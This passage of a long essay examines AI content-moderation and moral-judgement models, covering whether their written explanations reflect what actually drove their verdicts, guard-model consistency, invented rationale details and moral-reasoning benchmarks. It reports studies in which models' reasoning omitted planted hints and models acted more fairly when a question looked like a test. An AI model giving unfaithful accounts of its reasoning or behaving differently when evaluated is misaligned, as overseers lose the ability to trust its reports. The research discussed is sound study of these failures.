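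Agreement on past cases is still not enough, since a model could agree on all of them and then treat a threatening voice message as harmless. We also expect someone who understands a rule to apply it sensibly to new cases and to accept correction. Tests with altered policies check part of this, and a model fails them if its verdict changes when an exception is only moved to another place in the policy. *Annotation Sensitivity* found that the layout of the task changed human annotators' labels too. A common objection to Kripke's account is that a whole community can misapply its own rule. For example, if a platform bans credible threats and all its moderators dismiss credible ones from ex-partners as bluster, a model that agrees with them is wrong under the platform's own policy.

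### A correct verdict under a bad policy

A model can also apply a policy correctly when the policy itself is wrong. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a test that applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. Under the most permissive policy, every image counts as safe, including one of self-harm. Under the strictest, 59% count as unsafe, including one of a couple embracing. A model has to label the embrace unsafe to get full marks. This is a reasonable test of whether it follows a policy, but the score doesn't show whether an embrace is harmful.

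The second policy in the invented table requires the platform to remove the woman's post, which is a bad result for her. The platform might still prefer a model that applied the policy as written. If models replaced its rules with their own judgements of harm, nobody could predict which posts would stay up, and rewriting a bad rule might not correct the results. But a model that follows the policy also applies a bad rule to every post, whereas some human moderators would have noticed that the woman was the target and left her post up. A platform could reduce this risk by including the rule's purpose in the model's instructions and having it refer a case to a person when applying the rule seems to defeat that purpose.

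Whether a policy-reading model judges the woman's post for the right reason therefore depends on the policy as well as the model. Under the first policy in the table, a model that follows the text keeps her post up because she is the target and is asking for help, which is also why the post is harmless. Under the second, the same model removes the post because it contains a death threat. The model follows both policies equally well, but the second requires it to ignore the most important fact about the post.

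## Are the reasons a system gives the reasons it judged by?

Suppose a policy-reading model keeps the woman's post up and writes, "The writer is the target of the threat and is asking for help." This is true and a good reason to keep the post, but it may not have affected the verdict. The model might have kept the post because it ends with "What should I do?", and then written about the target because people usually defend such decisions that way.

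An explanation is faithful if it states what led to the verdict. A faithful explanation can describe a bad decision, for example if a model removes a post only because it contains the words "kill you" and says so. A moderator can check whether an explanation is a good argument by reading it beside the post, but finding out whether it is faithful usually requires an experiment.

### Testing an explanation

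In one kind of experiment, researchers add an influence that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Suppose an auditor adds the note "A senior moderator thinks this is harmful" to 100 posts. The model changes 30 of its verdicts from harmless to harmful, and 6 of those 30 explanations mention the note. Models sometimes answer differently when asked twice, so suppose 5 of the verdicts would have changed anyway. The note then caused about 25 changes, and at most 6 of those explanations (24%) mention it.

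In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted influences in models' prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the right answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, depending on the model and the influence.

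Developers later trained "reasoning models" to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and it seemed possible that this reasoning would be more faithful. Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers planted hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were mostly about general knowledge and science, not harm.

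This test can find omissions in an explanation, but it can't rule them out. A model's explanations might include the senior moderator's note every time but never the word "Muslim", even though that word also affected its judgements.

An auditor can also change the written reasoning before the model reaches its verdict, provided the model writes its reasoning first. If the model has written that the woman is the target, the auditor can change this to "the writer made the threat" and let the model continue. If the model now removes the post, the written reasoning has some effect on the verdict. If it still keeps the post, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or may have reread the post and corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and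 cut it short, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

The easiest test is to hide the verdict and have readers infer it from the rationale, the model's written reasons. If readers infer "keep" from the rationale for a removal, the rationale does not support the verdict. But this test catches only contradictions. A model that kept the woman's post because of the words "What should I do?" but wrote about the target in its rationale would pass easily.

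### Rationales that contradict the verdict

Guard models sometimes give verdicts that contradict their own rationales. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls it under-enforcement when a model describes a harm in its rationale but marks the text safe, and over-enforcement when it describes something acceptable but marks the text unsafe. The paper reports both errors in a guard model trained in the ordinary way to write rationales.

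To measure this, the researchers had a language model give each rationale two scores. Policy grounding is how well the rationale applies the written policy, and decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the rationale. They combined the two:

consistency = *λ* × (policy grounding) + (1 − *λ*) × (decision entailment)

Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. When the researchers grouped a guard model's outputs by this score, the model's F1 was lower in the less consistent groups. A poor match between rationale, policy and verdict is therefore a sign that the verdict may be wrong.

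The researchers then trained guard models to be more consistent. On ten public tests, the seven-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6 for requests and 81.7 for answers, compared with 80.8 and 81.2 for GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that also writes its reasoning first. After training, the average consistency score on requests rose from 8.02 to 9.39 out of 10. Another comparison in the same paper gives the starting score as 8.39, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

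More consistent models were not always more accurate. The researchers also trained smaller models, each without one part of the method. The model trained without the specially written rationales scored 8.53 for consistency on requests, but its F1 was only 74.1. The model trained without the other part, which adjusts a model's internal workings, was less consistent, at 8.20, but had a higher F1 of 80.6.

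The training rationales were also written after the verdicts. The researchers gave a "teacher" model each text and its label, and asked for a rationale. If the platform did this with the woman's post, the teacher would have to justify the label "harmful". The researchers discard rationales that misapply the policy or don't support the verdict, but this one might survive, because the third annotator's strict reading of the exception supports it. If it did, the guard model would learn to produce justifications for the annotators' mistake as well as repeat it.

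The scoring instructions could add to the problem, because one of their examples of a partial contradiction is a rationale that identifies "sensitive words" followed by a verdict of harmless. A rationale that noted the words "kill you" and correctly explained why the post was harmless might therefore lose points, even though the scoring model is also instructed to consider context.

The other part of the training method concerns attention heads, components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers found that the heads that most affected the rationale were partly different from those that most affected the verdict. They then trained the model to keep the activity of both groups close to the pattern in its most consistent outputs, which raised the larger model's F1 on requests from 81.1 to 81.6. The difference between the two groups suggests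 that writing a rationale and reaching a verdict are partly separate processes, but it doesn't show that changing the rationale would change the verdict.

### Invented details

A rationale can agree with its verdict and still be false. A model judging the woman's post might write that her ex has attacked her before, which the post doesn't mention. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such invented details in the rationales of systems that judge memes. They split each rationale into single claims about the image and used an automatic verifier to check each one against it.

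When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B model to explain and judge the memes directly, the verifier found support for 73% to 81% of the model's claims, depending on the collection. The model made mistakes about details and relations, such as who is doing what to whom, more often than about which objects were present.

The table shows results for memes about COVID-19, all with the same underlying model.

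| Method | Correct verdicts (%) | Supported claims about the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct explanation | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| U-CoT+, which turns the meme into text before reasoning | 72.0 | 63.9 |
| Thyme, which can crop and inspect the image | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| TCG-RL, the researchers' own method | 78.0 | 94.5 |

U-CoT+ and Thyme gave more correct verdicts than direct explanation but made slightly or considerably more unsupported claims. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the rationales were improving too. With direct explanation, the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model also made slightly more unsupported claims than the small one in all four collections.

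TCG-RL rewards a model for inspecting part of an image only if this makes its rationale more accurate than one written without inspection tools. The improvement is large, but the reward and the test use the same kind of automatic check, so the model may have learned partly to avoid claims that the check tends to reject.

The researchers also examined rationales that contained no mistakes about the image, and found that models sometimes correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong target or kind of harm. For example, a system might say that a meme attacks one politician when the annotators had recorded an attack on a whole community, and an ordinary test would still count its verdict as correct.

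This study measures whether rationales are true, which is different from whether they are faithful to how the model reached its verdict. If a model mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and calls a picture threatening, its rationale is false but may faithfully report why it reached that verdict. A rationale could also describe the picture accurately without giving any of the reasons for the verdict. False rationales are a problem whether or not they are faithful, since a moderator can't justify removing a picture because of a rifle that isn't there.

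### Explaining reasoning that nobody can read

Writing a rationale for every verdict is slow, so some developers train models to reason without words. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains guard models to reason in hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself before giving a verdict. The eight-billion-parameter version takes about 57 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and has a slightly higher average F1 (84.9 against 84.0).

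A separate small model called an audit decoder explains why the guard model flagged a text, using the text and the guard model's hidden states. The researchers prevented the decoder's training from changing the guard model, and the decoder runs only when someone asks for an audit, so its explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The explanation could still accurately describe how the guard model reached that verdict.

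An LLM judge found up to 87.7% of the explanations acceptable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decoder can read the text that the guard model judged. Any competent language model could write an acceptable paragraph about death threats from the woman's post alone. But Liu and colleagues report that explanations are better with the hidden states than with the text alone, so the decoder probably gets some information from them.

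But the decoder learned to write explanations from shortened versions of existing rationales, not from a record of what caused the guard model's verdicts. It may have learned what people or models typically write about such cases. A better test would use a guard model deliberately trained to react to "kill you". If the decoder explained that model's verdict on the woman's post by saying that she had threatened someone, the explanation would be plausible but false. If it wrote that the verdict depended on the phrase "kill you", we would have much better evidence that it could read the hidden states.

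### Moral language and moral choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) built on the findings of Turpin's group and Anthropic by asking whether language models' moral arguments fit their moral choices. Thirteen models gave more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other language models then sorted the arguments by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In the first two stages, people reason about punishment and their own interests. In the next two they appeal to rules and what others expect, and in the last two to abstract principles such as human rights.

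The models' arguments belonged to the last two stages, five and six, 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for people. Only 10% of the models' arguments belonged to stage four, the stage of rules and social order, compared with about half of people's. The researchers also found that the models' arguments were fairly closely associated with the actions they recommended, with a Cramér's V of 0.61. But some models combined arguments from stage five or six with choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage three or four. This gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for the large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

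Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The mismatch between the models' arguments and their choices is the better evidence for this. High-stage arguments alone are weak evidence, because a person could learn about human rights from a book and then sincerely judge by them. The models' lack of a human childhood doesn't show that the principles they cite had no effect on their answers.

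A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its choice is hard to measure. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, not the actions they chose, because someone at any stage can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma. If a model appeals to universal rights and then advises Heinz not to steal the drug, its answer might be inconsistent, or the advice might follow from the chemist's rights. Assigning a stage to the choice itself requires a further judgement. A more direct test would be to change the principle in the model's written argument and see whether its recommendation changes.

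### Do people know their own reasons?

People also give reasons that did not lead to their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes, much as an outside observer would.

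Critics accepted that this can happen but doubted that it is so common. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that many of the experiments compared groups in different conditions. A participant sees only one condition, so she can't observe the difference the researchers want her to report. People may also report their reasons accurately when they have deliberated. Someone who chose a flat because it was the only one she could afford probably knows why she chose it.

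Jonathan Haidt made a similar claim about moral judgement in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. He described interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately said this was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and when the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many still said it was wrong but could not say why. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

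Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that many participants don't believe the story. If someone thinks the siblings will probably be harmed, harm is still her reason, and an interviewer doesn't refute it by telling her that no harm occurred. Others argue that the act was reckless even if it ended well, just as drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. McHugh and colleagues later defended the original interpretation, reporting that people who cited harm as their reason often didn't apply that principle consistently to other cases. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that people sometimes reach moral verdicts first and look for reasons afterwards, but failing to convince an interviewer doesn't prove that they had no reason.

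The same problem affects moderation. If the platform asked the third annotator why she had marked the woman's post harmful, she might cite the wording of the exception. That could be her real reason, or she might have reacted to the threat first and found the wording later. Recording which guideline each annotator cited would be useful, but the annotators may not have relied on the guidelines they cited. A model trained on such records would therefore learn from reasons that may not have produced the labels.

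A platform that demands faithful explanations from its software may therefore be asking for more than it gets from its moderators. It needs to justify that difference, although this doesn't excuse a model that invents reasons.

### Can a reason found afterwards justify a verdict?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that explanations of what led a system to its decision are often the wrong thing to ask for. They compare AI decisions to court judgments. An American appeals court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors. It doesn't normally investigate whether her years as a prosecutor really drove her decision. Even she may not know her true motives, but the decision can still be justified.

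This relies on the distinction between reasons that explain a verdict and reasons that justify it. The fact that the woman is the target helps justify keeping her post up, whether the model considered it before the verdict, afterwards or not at all. A moderator who learned this fact from a second model would understand why the verdict was correct.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a platform with good justifications no longer needs to know how its system works. An accurate account of how the system works often shows only that it relied on proxies. Suppose the classifier correctly keeps the woman's post because the phrase "What should I do?" lowered the post's score. A moderator who learned this would still not know why the post was harmless, and she might reject a correct verdict because the system had reached it in a silly way. Learning that the woman was the target would tell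 the moderator why the post was harmless.

Reliabilists can object that the reasons add nothing, because only the system's success rate supports the verdict. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and writes an argument for each verdict. If the first marks the woman's post harmful and the second marks it harmless, it seems obvious that the moderator should believe the first.

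Defenders of justification reply that it depends on what the second system writes. The first system is wrong in 1% of cases, and this may be one of them. Suppose the second system writes that the woman is quoting a threat made against her, and the moderator reads the post and confirms this. That fact defeats the moderator's justification for trusting the first system's verdict. She can no longer use its 99% accuracy to judge how likely the verdict is to be right in this case.

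This seems correct, but the argument has to be very strong evidence to outweigh such a large difference in reliability. If the systems judged 10,000 posts and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 2,060, and the first would be right on 1,980 of those. Before reading any arguments, the moderator should expect the first system to be right 96% of the time when the systems disagree.

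Now suppose she reads the second system's arguments and finds them convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 10% of the cases where it is wrong. That gives 72 convincing arguments for correct verdicts and 198 for wrong ones. The second system would be right in only 27% of the disagreements where its argument convinced her, so she should usually still side with the first. If she were convinced by only 1% of the arguments for wrong verdicts, there would be about 20 of these, and the second system would be right in 78% of the disagreements where its argument convinced her.

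The woman's post is an easier case than these averages suggest, because the moderator can check the decisive fact by reading two sentences. An argument about a coded slur in a community she didn't know would be much harder to check.

### A system that can defend anything

A language model can usually write an argument for either verdict. Asked to defend removing the woman's post, it might write that the post contains an explicit death threat, that the policy exempts only condemnation and awareness-raising, and that a request for advice is neither. If the model would have argued equally well for either verdict, its argument is no evidence that the verdict is right. If the moderator in the calculation above found arguments for wrong verdicts just as convincing as those for correct ones, the second system's chance of being right in a disagreement would stay at about 4%, however many arguments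 she read.

Defenders of after-the-fact justification can accept this and still hold that the arguments have some value. A lawyer's defence of her client isn't evidence that he is innocent, since defending him is her job. But if she produces a train ticket that shows he was in another city, the ticket is evidence. Likewise, the moderator learns nothing from the fact that the model defends a verdict, but she may learn a lot from the facts it cites. Defenders add that a good argument is still good even if people fail to notice bad ones, and that a more reliable system would have fewer wrong verdicts to defend.

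They also expect false verdicts to be harder to defend, because an argument for one must contain a mistake somewhere, and people are better at spotting mistakes in other people's reasoning than in their own. Less consistent rationales did tend to go with less accurate verdicts, which gives this some support. But the mistake can be an omission, which is harder to spot than a contradiction. Every statement in the argument for removing the woman's post could be true, even though the argument leaves out that she is the one in danger. A careful moderator can catch the omission if that fact is in the post, but not if it is in an earlier message the moderator can't see.

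A platform could reduce this risk by asking the model to argue for both verdicts and showing the moderator both arguments. For the woman's post, the moderator would see that one argument depends on a narrow reading of the exception and the other on who made the threat. If both seemed equally good, she would know that the case was difficult and that neither rationale should settle it. This is more work, and people might still prefer the better-written argument.

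Another danger is visible only across many cases. Suppose the classifier removes quoted threats more often when the post mentions that the ex is Muslim. For each removal, a second model writes that the exception doesn't cover requests for advice. For each similar post that stays up, the second model writes that asking for advice is a way of condemning the threat. Both are reasonable readings of the guideline, so a moderator who sees one case at a time will notice nothing wrong.

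Those who think justification is enough answer that auditors can compare the stated reasons across cases. Such an audit could find the bias without looking inside the classifier. If the platform reads the exception narrowly for one woman and broadly for another, it owes them an explanation. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, then switches to treating the poorest first. Each rule might be defensible, but the hospital would also have to justify the switch.

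But the auditors would have to compare the right cases. If nobody thought of religion, they might blame the inconsistency on carelessness. A faithful explanation would have mentioned religion in the first case. Even in the court analogy, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, evidence that a trial judge had taken a bribe would matter however good her written opinion was. Similarly, learning that a classifier reacts to religion is a reason to review all its verdicts, even though it doesn't show that every one is wrong.

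Faithful explanations also help a platform predict what its system will do next. A good argument about the woman's situation may justify keeping her post up, but if the classifier actually reacted to "What should I do?", it may also keep up real threats that contain the phrase. Someone deciding about one post can rely on a sound reason even if the system never used it. But deciding whether the system should judge the next million posts requires knowing what it does use, or at least having tested it on many posts where the sound reason and the likely proxies would lead to different decisions.

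There is also disagreement about who should write the justifications. Some of the philosophers who defend them imagine a second model for this, trained on moral philosophy and the relevant subject. Babic and colleagues are sceptical, because a machine can't work out from facts alone which moral principle should take priority, and a model that has learned what most people believe may repeat their mistakes. They would generally leave the justification to people. On a large platform, people could write justifications for only a small share of decisions, such as those that someone appeals. For the rest, a model might draft the reasons, but a person would still have to decide whether being the target of a threat is a stronger reason to keep a post up than the exception's wording is to take it down.

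## Can a system judge harm better than the people it learned from?

A model that has learned what most people believe may repeat their mistakes, as Babic and colleagues warn, but it doesn't have to repeat all of them. A pupil who learns arithmetic from a careless teacher can make fewer mistakes than the teacher, because the teacher's slips don't fit the method that most of the examples follow. Whether this can happen with judgements of harm depends on what kinds of mistakes people make. It is also unclear how anyone would find out that a model judged harm better than the people it learned from.

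### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put online a system called Delphi that gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it by training a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The paper's 2022 revision counted a verdict as correct if it matched what people had said. By that measure, Delphi was correct on 92.8% of examples outside its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time.

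Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts how people judge, not how they should. If labels only report people's reactions, a system that reproduces them works as intended. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues replied that a system which issues moral verdicts is already prescribing. A survey might report that 70% of people disapprove of something, but Delphi answered "It's wrong", which is a claim about how people ought to act. Conflicting opinions are useful in a survey, but a system that must give one verdict can only contradict itself or favour some people's opinions over others'. Talat and colleagues also objected that the average judgement cannot replace ethics, which people work out through debate and dissent. They concluded that nobody could reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the people who supplied its data.

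The complaint about prescribing is right, but Delphi could have avoided part of it by answering "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong." A platform can't avoid it by rewording its notice. If it removes a post because a model predicts that people would disapprove, it has acted on their disapproval. The claim about mimicry, by contrast, depends on how learning works.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that users found flaws in Delphi almost immediately. The Delphi team soon labelled the site more clearly as a research demonstration, released updates meant to reduce racist and sexist verdicts, and published a response to critics. The 2022 revision of the Delphi paper presents the system as only half of a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, in which general principles sometimes overrule popular verdicts. A journal version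 followed in 2025. Yejin Choi, who worked on Delphi, also co-wrote *MoReBench*, a test that grades a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusions.

### How a learner can exceed its labels

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when many people judge the same thing. Suppose 15 annotators judge a post separately and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

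C(15, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(15 − *k*)

for every *k* from 8 to 15. Here *k* is the number of annotators who are right, and C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 15. The total is 95%. A model can gain in the same way even if each post has only one label, because it gives similar posts similar scores and so pools the verdicts of everyone who labelled them. The effect reverses if people are usually wrong. When each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 21% of the time.

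A general pattern can also override a single mistake. Suppose an annotator accidentally clicks "harmless" on one of 300 threats to burn down a house. To reproduce that label, a model would have to treat the post differently from 299 others that closely resemble it. Unless training continues until the model has memorised its examples, it will usually classify the post as harmful. Rare correct labels can be lost in the same way. If most annotators misread posts in which people quote threats they have received, the pattern in those wrong labels can override the few correct ones.

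The table shows both effects for 10,000 invented posts with one label each. On 9,000 ordinary posts, annotators make random mistakes 20% of the time. In the other 1,000, people quote a threat when asking for help, and annotators wrongly label 90% of these posts harmful. The model has learned the usual label for each kind of post.

| | Ordinary posts | Posts quoting a threat | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
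| Correct labels | 7,200 of 9,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 73% |
| Correct verdicts by the model | 9,000 of 9,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Verdicts that match the label | 7,200 of 9,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 81% |

The model is right far more often than the annotators whose labels it learned from, so it does more than mimic them. But annotators misjudged posts like that of the woman who quoted her ex's death threat nine times out of ten, and the model misjudges them every time. The developer sees only the 81% figure and so can't tell that the model has improved on the labels for one kind of post and done worse on the other.

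To correct a mistake that nearly all annotators share, a model needs information from outside their labels. Language models have usually learned from a lot of other text before anyone trains them on labels. News reports and court judgments, for example, distinguish between making a threat and reporting one. A model that has learned this distinction might apply it to the woman's post even though the annotators didn't. Training on the labels may weaken the distinction, but perhaps not completely, since Zhao and colleagues found that chat models still represented many harmless requests as harmless while refusing them.

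Other text can correct a mistake in the human labels only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires. It ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harm for the greater good. They had predicted that Delphi would lean towards the views of young, English-speaking North Americans, because such people had probably supplied most of the judgements it learned from. Averaging 1.7 million judgements therefore seems to have preserved what the annotators had in common.

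The exact ranking is less certain. On one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement in early trials, so the researchers also measured how consistently it rejected mild opposites such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history." Some of the differences may come from how Delphi handled words like "sometimes". A shared leaning is also not necessarily a mistake, because fairness may matter more than loyalty. The questionnaires can't show whether it does.

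### Moral performance and moral competence

A model might judge every kind of post better than its annotators and still rely on proxies for harm. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally.

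Some philosophers would say that moral competence also requires concern for others and responsibility for one's actions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models lack moral competence in that strong sense. A platform that wants correct verdicts for the right reasons needs only the weaker kind.

Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for it. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may reproduce patterns of moral argument from its training text instead of reasoning about the case. Tests designed for humans are of little use because the training text probably already contains the questions and people's answers to them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. One of their examples is about sperm donation within a family. *Moral evaluations*, a set of course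 slides by Moore and Gottlieb, uses two versions of such a case. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. The family relationships are the same in both, so a model that has only learned the usual condemnation of incest might object to both.

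Another obstacle is that many considerations can matter in a single case, while others are irrelevant. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest using cases with many details, some relevant and some not, that researchers can change one at a time. They also want researchers to repeat every case in different words and formats. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer in their own words.

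The remaining obstacle is that moral views differ between cultures and professions. A model may also answer from several incompatible viewpoints and have no stable one of its own. Haas and colleagues doubt that a clever test can solve this and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The evidence is more mixed than this suggests, partly because no single test can establish whether a system is morally competent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of the question's format, and that researchers sometimes hold models to standards people wouldn't meet either.

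### Noticing what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested the ethical abilities of language models. Most of the papers used scenarios that already pointed out what was morally relevant. But a moderator often has to find the one important sentence in a long post. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability and four others in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked people and six language models to identify the relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

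The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on four. The second used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded words. On these, three of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

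Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences were modest. Their statistical model gives each source of answers a score, and the chance that people prefer source A to source B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. The human answers have a score of 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so people would have preferred its answer 53% of the time in the first and 41% in the second. The other two models that fell behind would have won about 45% and 47% of comparisons. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each scenario from several, so the models were competing with better than average people. All six models are now old.

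*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) found that models decide less fairly when a scenario only hints at who is involved. Shafiei and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas involving people from different demographic groups, either naming the group or leaving the model to infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the model had to infer the group. A gap remained even when models inferred it correctly, so failure to recognise the group does not fully explain the difference. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave more fairly when a question looks like a test of fairness. A platform that tests a model mostly on scenarios that name the group may therefore overestimate the model's safety.

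The most optimistic results come from a reanalysis of *MoReBench*. For this test, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas, along with lists of what a good analysis of each should contain. Philosophers wrote the lists, and an LLM judge checked how much of each list a model's answer covered. Even the best models did surprisingly badly. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar reply that this was unfair, because the philosophers' task was to list everything relevant and the models' task was to write an answer. They had models write lists too, for 100 of the dilemmas. (Lazar also co-wrote the two more sceptical papers by Kilov's group.)

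| Model | Share of the philosophers' list covered by the model's own list (%) | Share covered by its ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models with philosophers on 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They chose dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so the comparison favoured people. This is some evidence that a model can notice what careful people miss.

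But the last two rows of the table show that the list from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the test measured moral insight, one would expect a larger gap. Many of the philosophers' points may fit almost any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a list shows what a model knows, and that organising those points into a sound answer is a further ability. The annotators who got the woman's post wrong might also have listed "who is being threatened" if someone had asked them what matters about threats, but they went wrong because they didn't apply it to her post.

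### The same case in different words

A system that judges by what matters should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this without assuming which verdict was right. They gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory with a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene at once, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. The researchers presented each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times.

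They measured whether a model's choices stayed the same across different wordings, moved in one direction as the stakes rose, and were predictable. A model that acts in half the runs and waits in the other half scores zero for predictability. A fourth measure used versions of each situation in which extra information made one option clearly right. When they combined the four scores, no model averaged more than 0.75 out of 1 across the three jobs.

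The most worrying result was the effect of wording. Rewording one of the situations changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one situation. Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, may not yet meaningfully apply to such systems.

That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers deliberately wrote dilemmas with two defensible options, and a small change in wording can change a decision when the reasons are evenly balanced. Sensitivity to wording is still a fault, but this result doesn't show that rewording would change a verdict on a clear threat. On the chemical leak, four of the nine models had combined scores of 0.98 or more. Three situations are too few to show which result is more typical.

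In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for a different kind of consistency, called transitivity. If a model treats physical cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect for authority, it should also treat cruelty as worse than disrespect. Otherwise, no ranking of the wrongs can explain the model's choices. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven kinds of violation. They used six sets of examples, each presented in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers.

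In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. That is far more than chance would produce, because seven violations make 21 pairs, and a model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. Only 8 sets passed when the researchers required 90%, and 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings. The results also differed in 26 of 30 comparisons when the researchers swapped which violation came first, which should not matter. In one of these comparisons, Grok, xAI's model, almost completely reversed its ranking, so the order must have affected its choices more than the violations themselves did.

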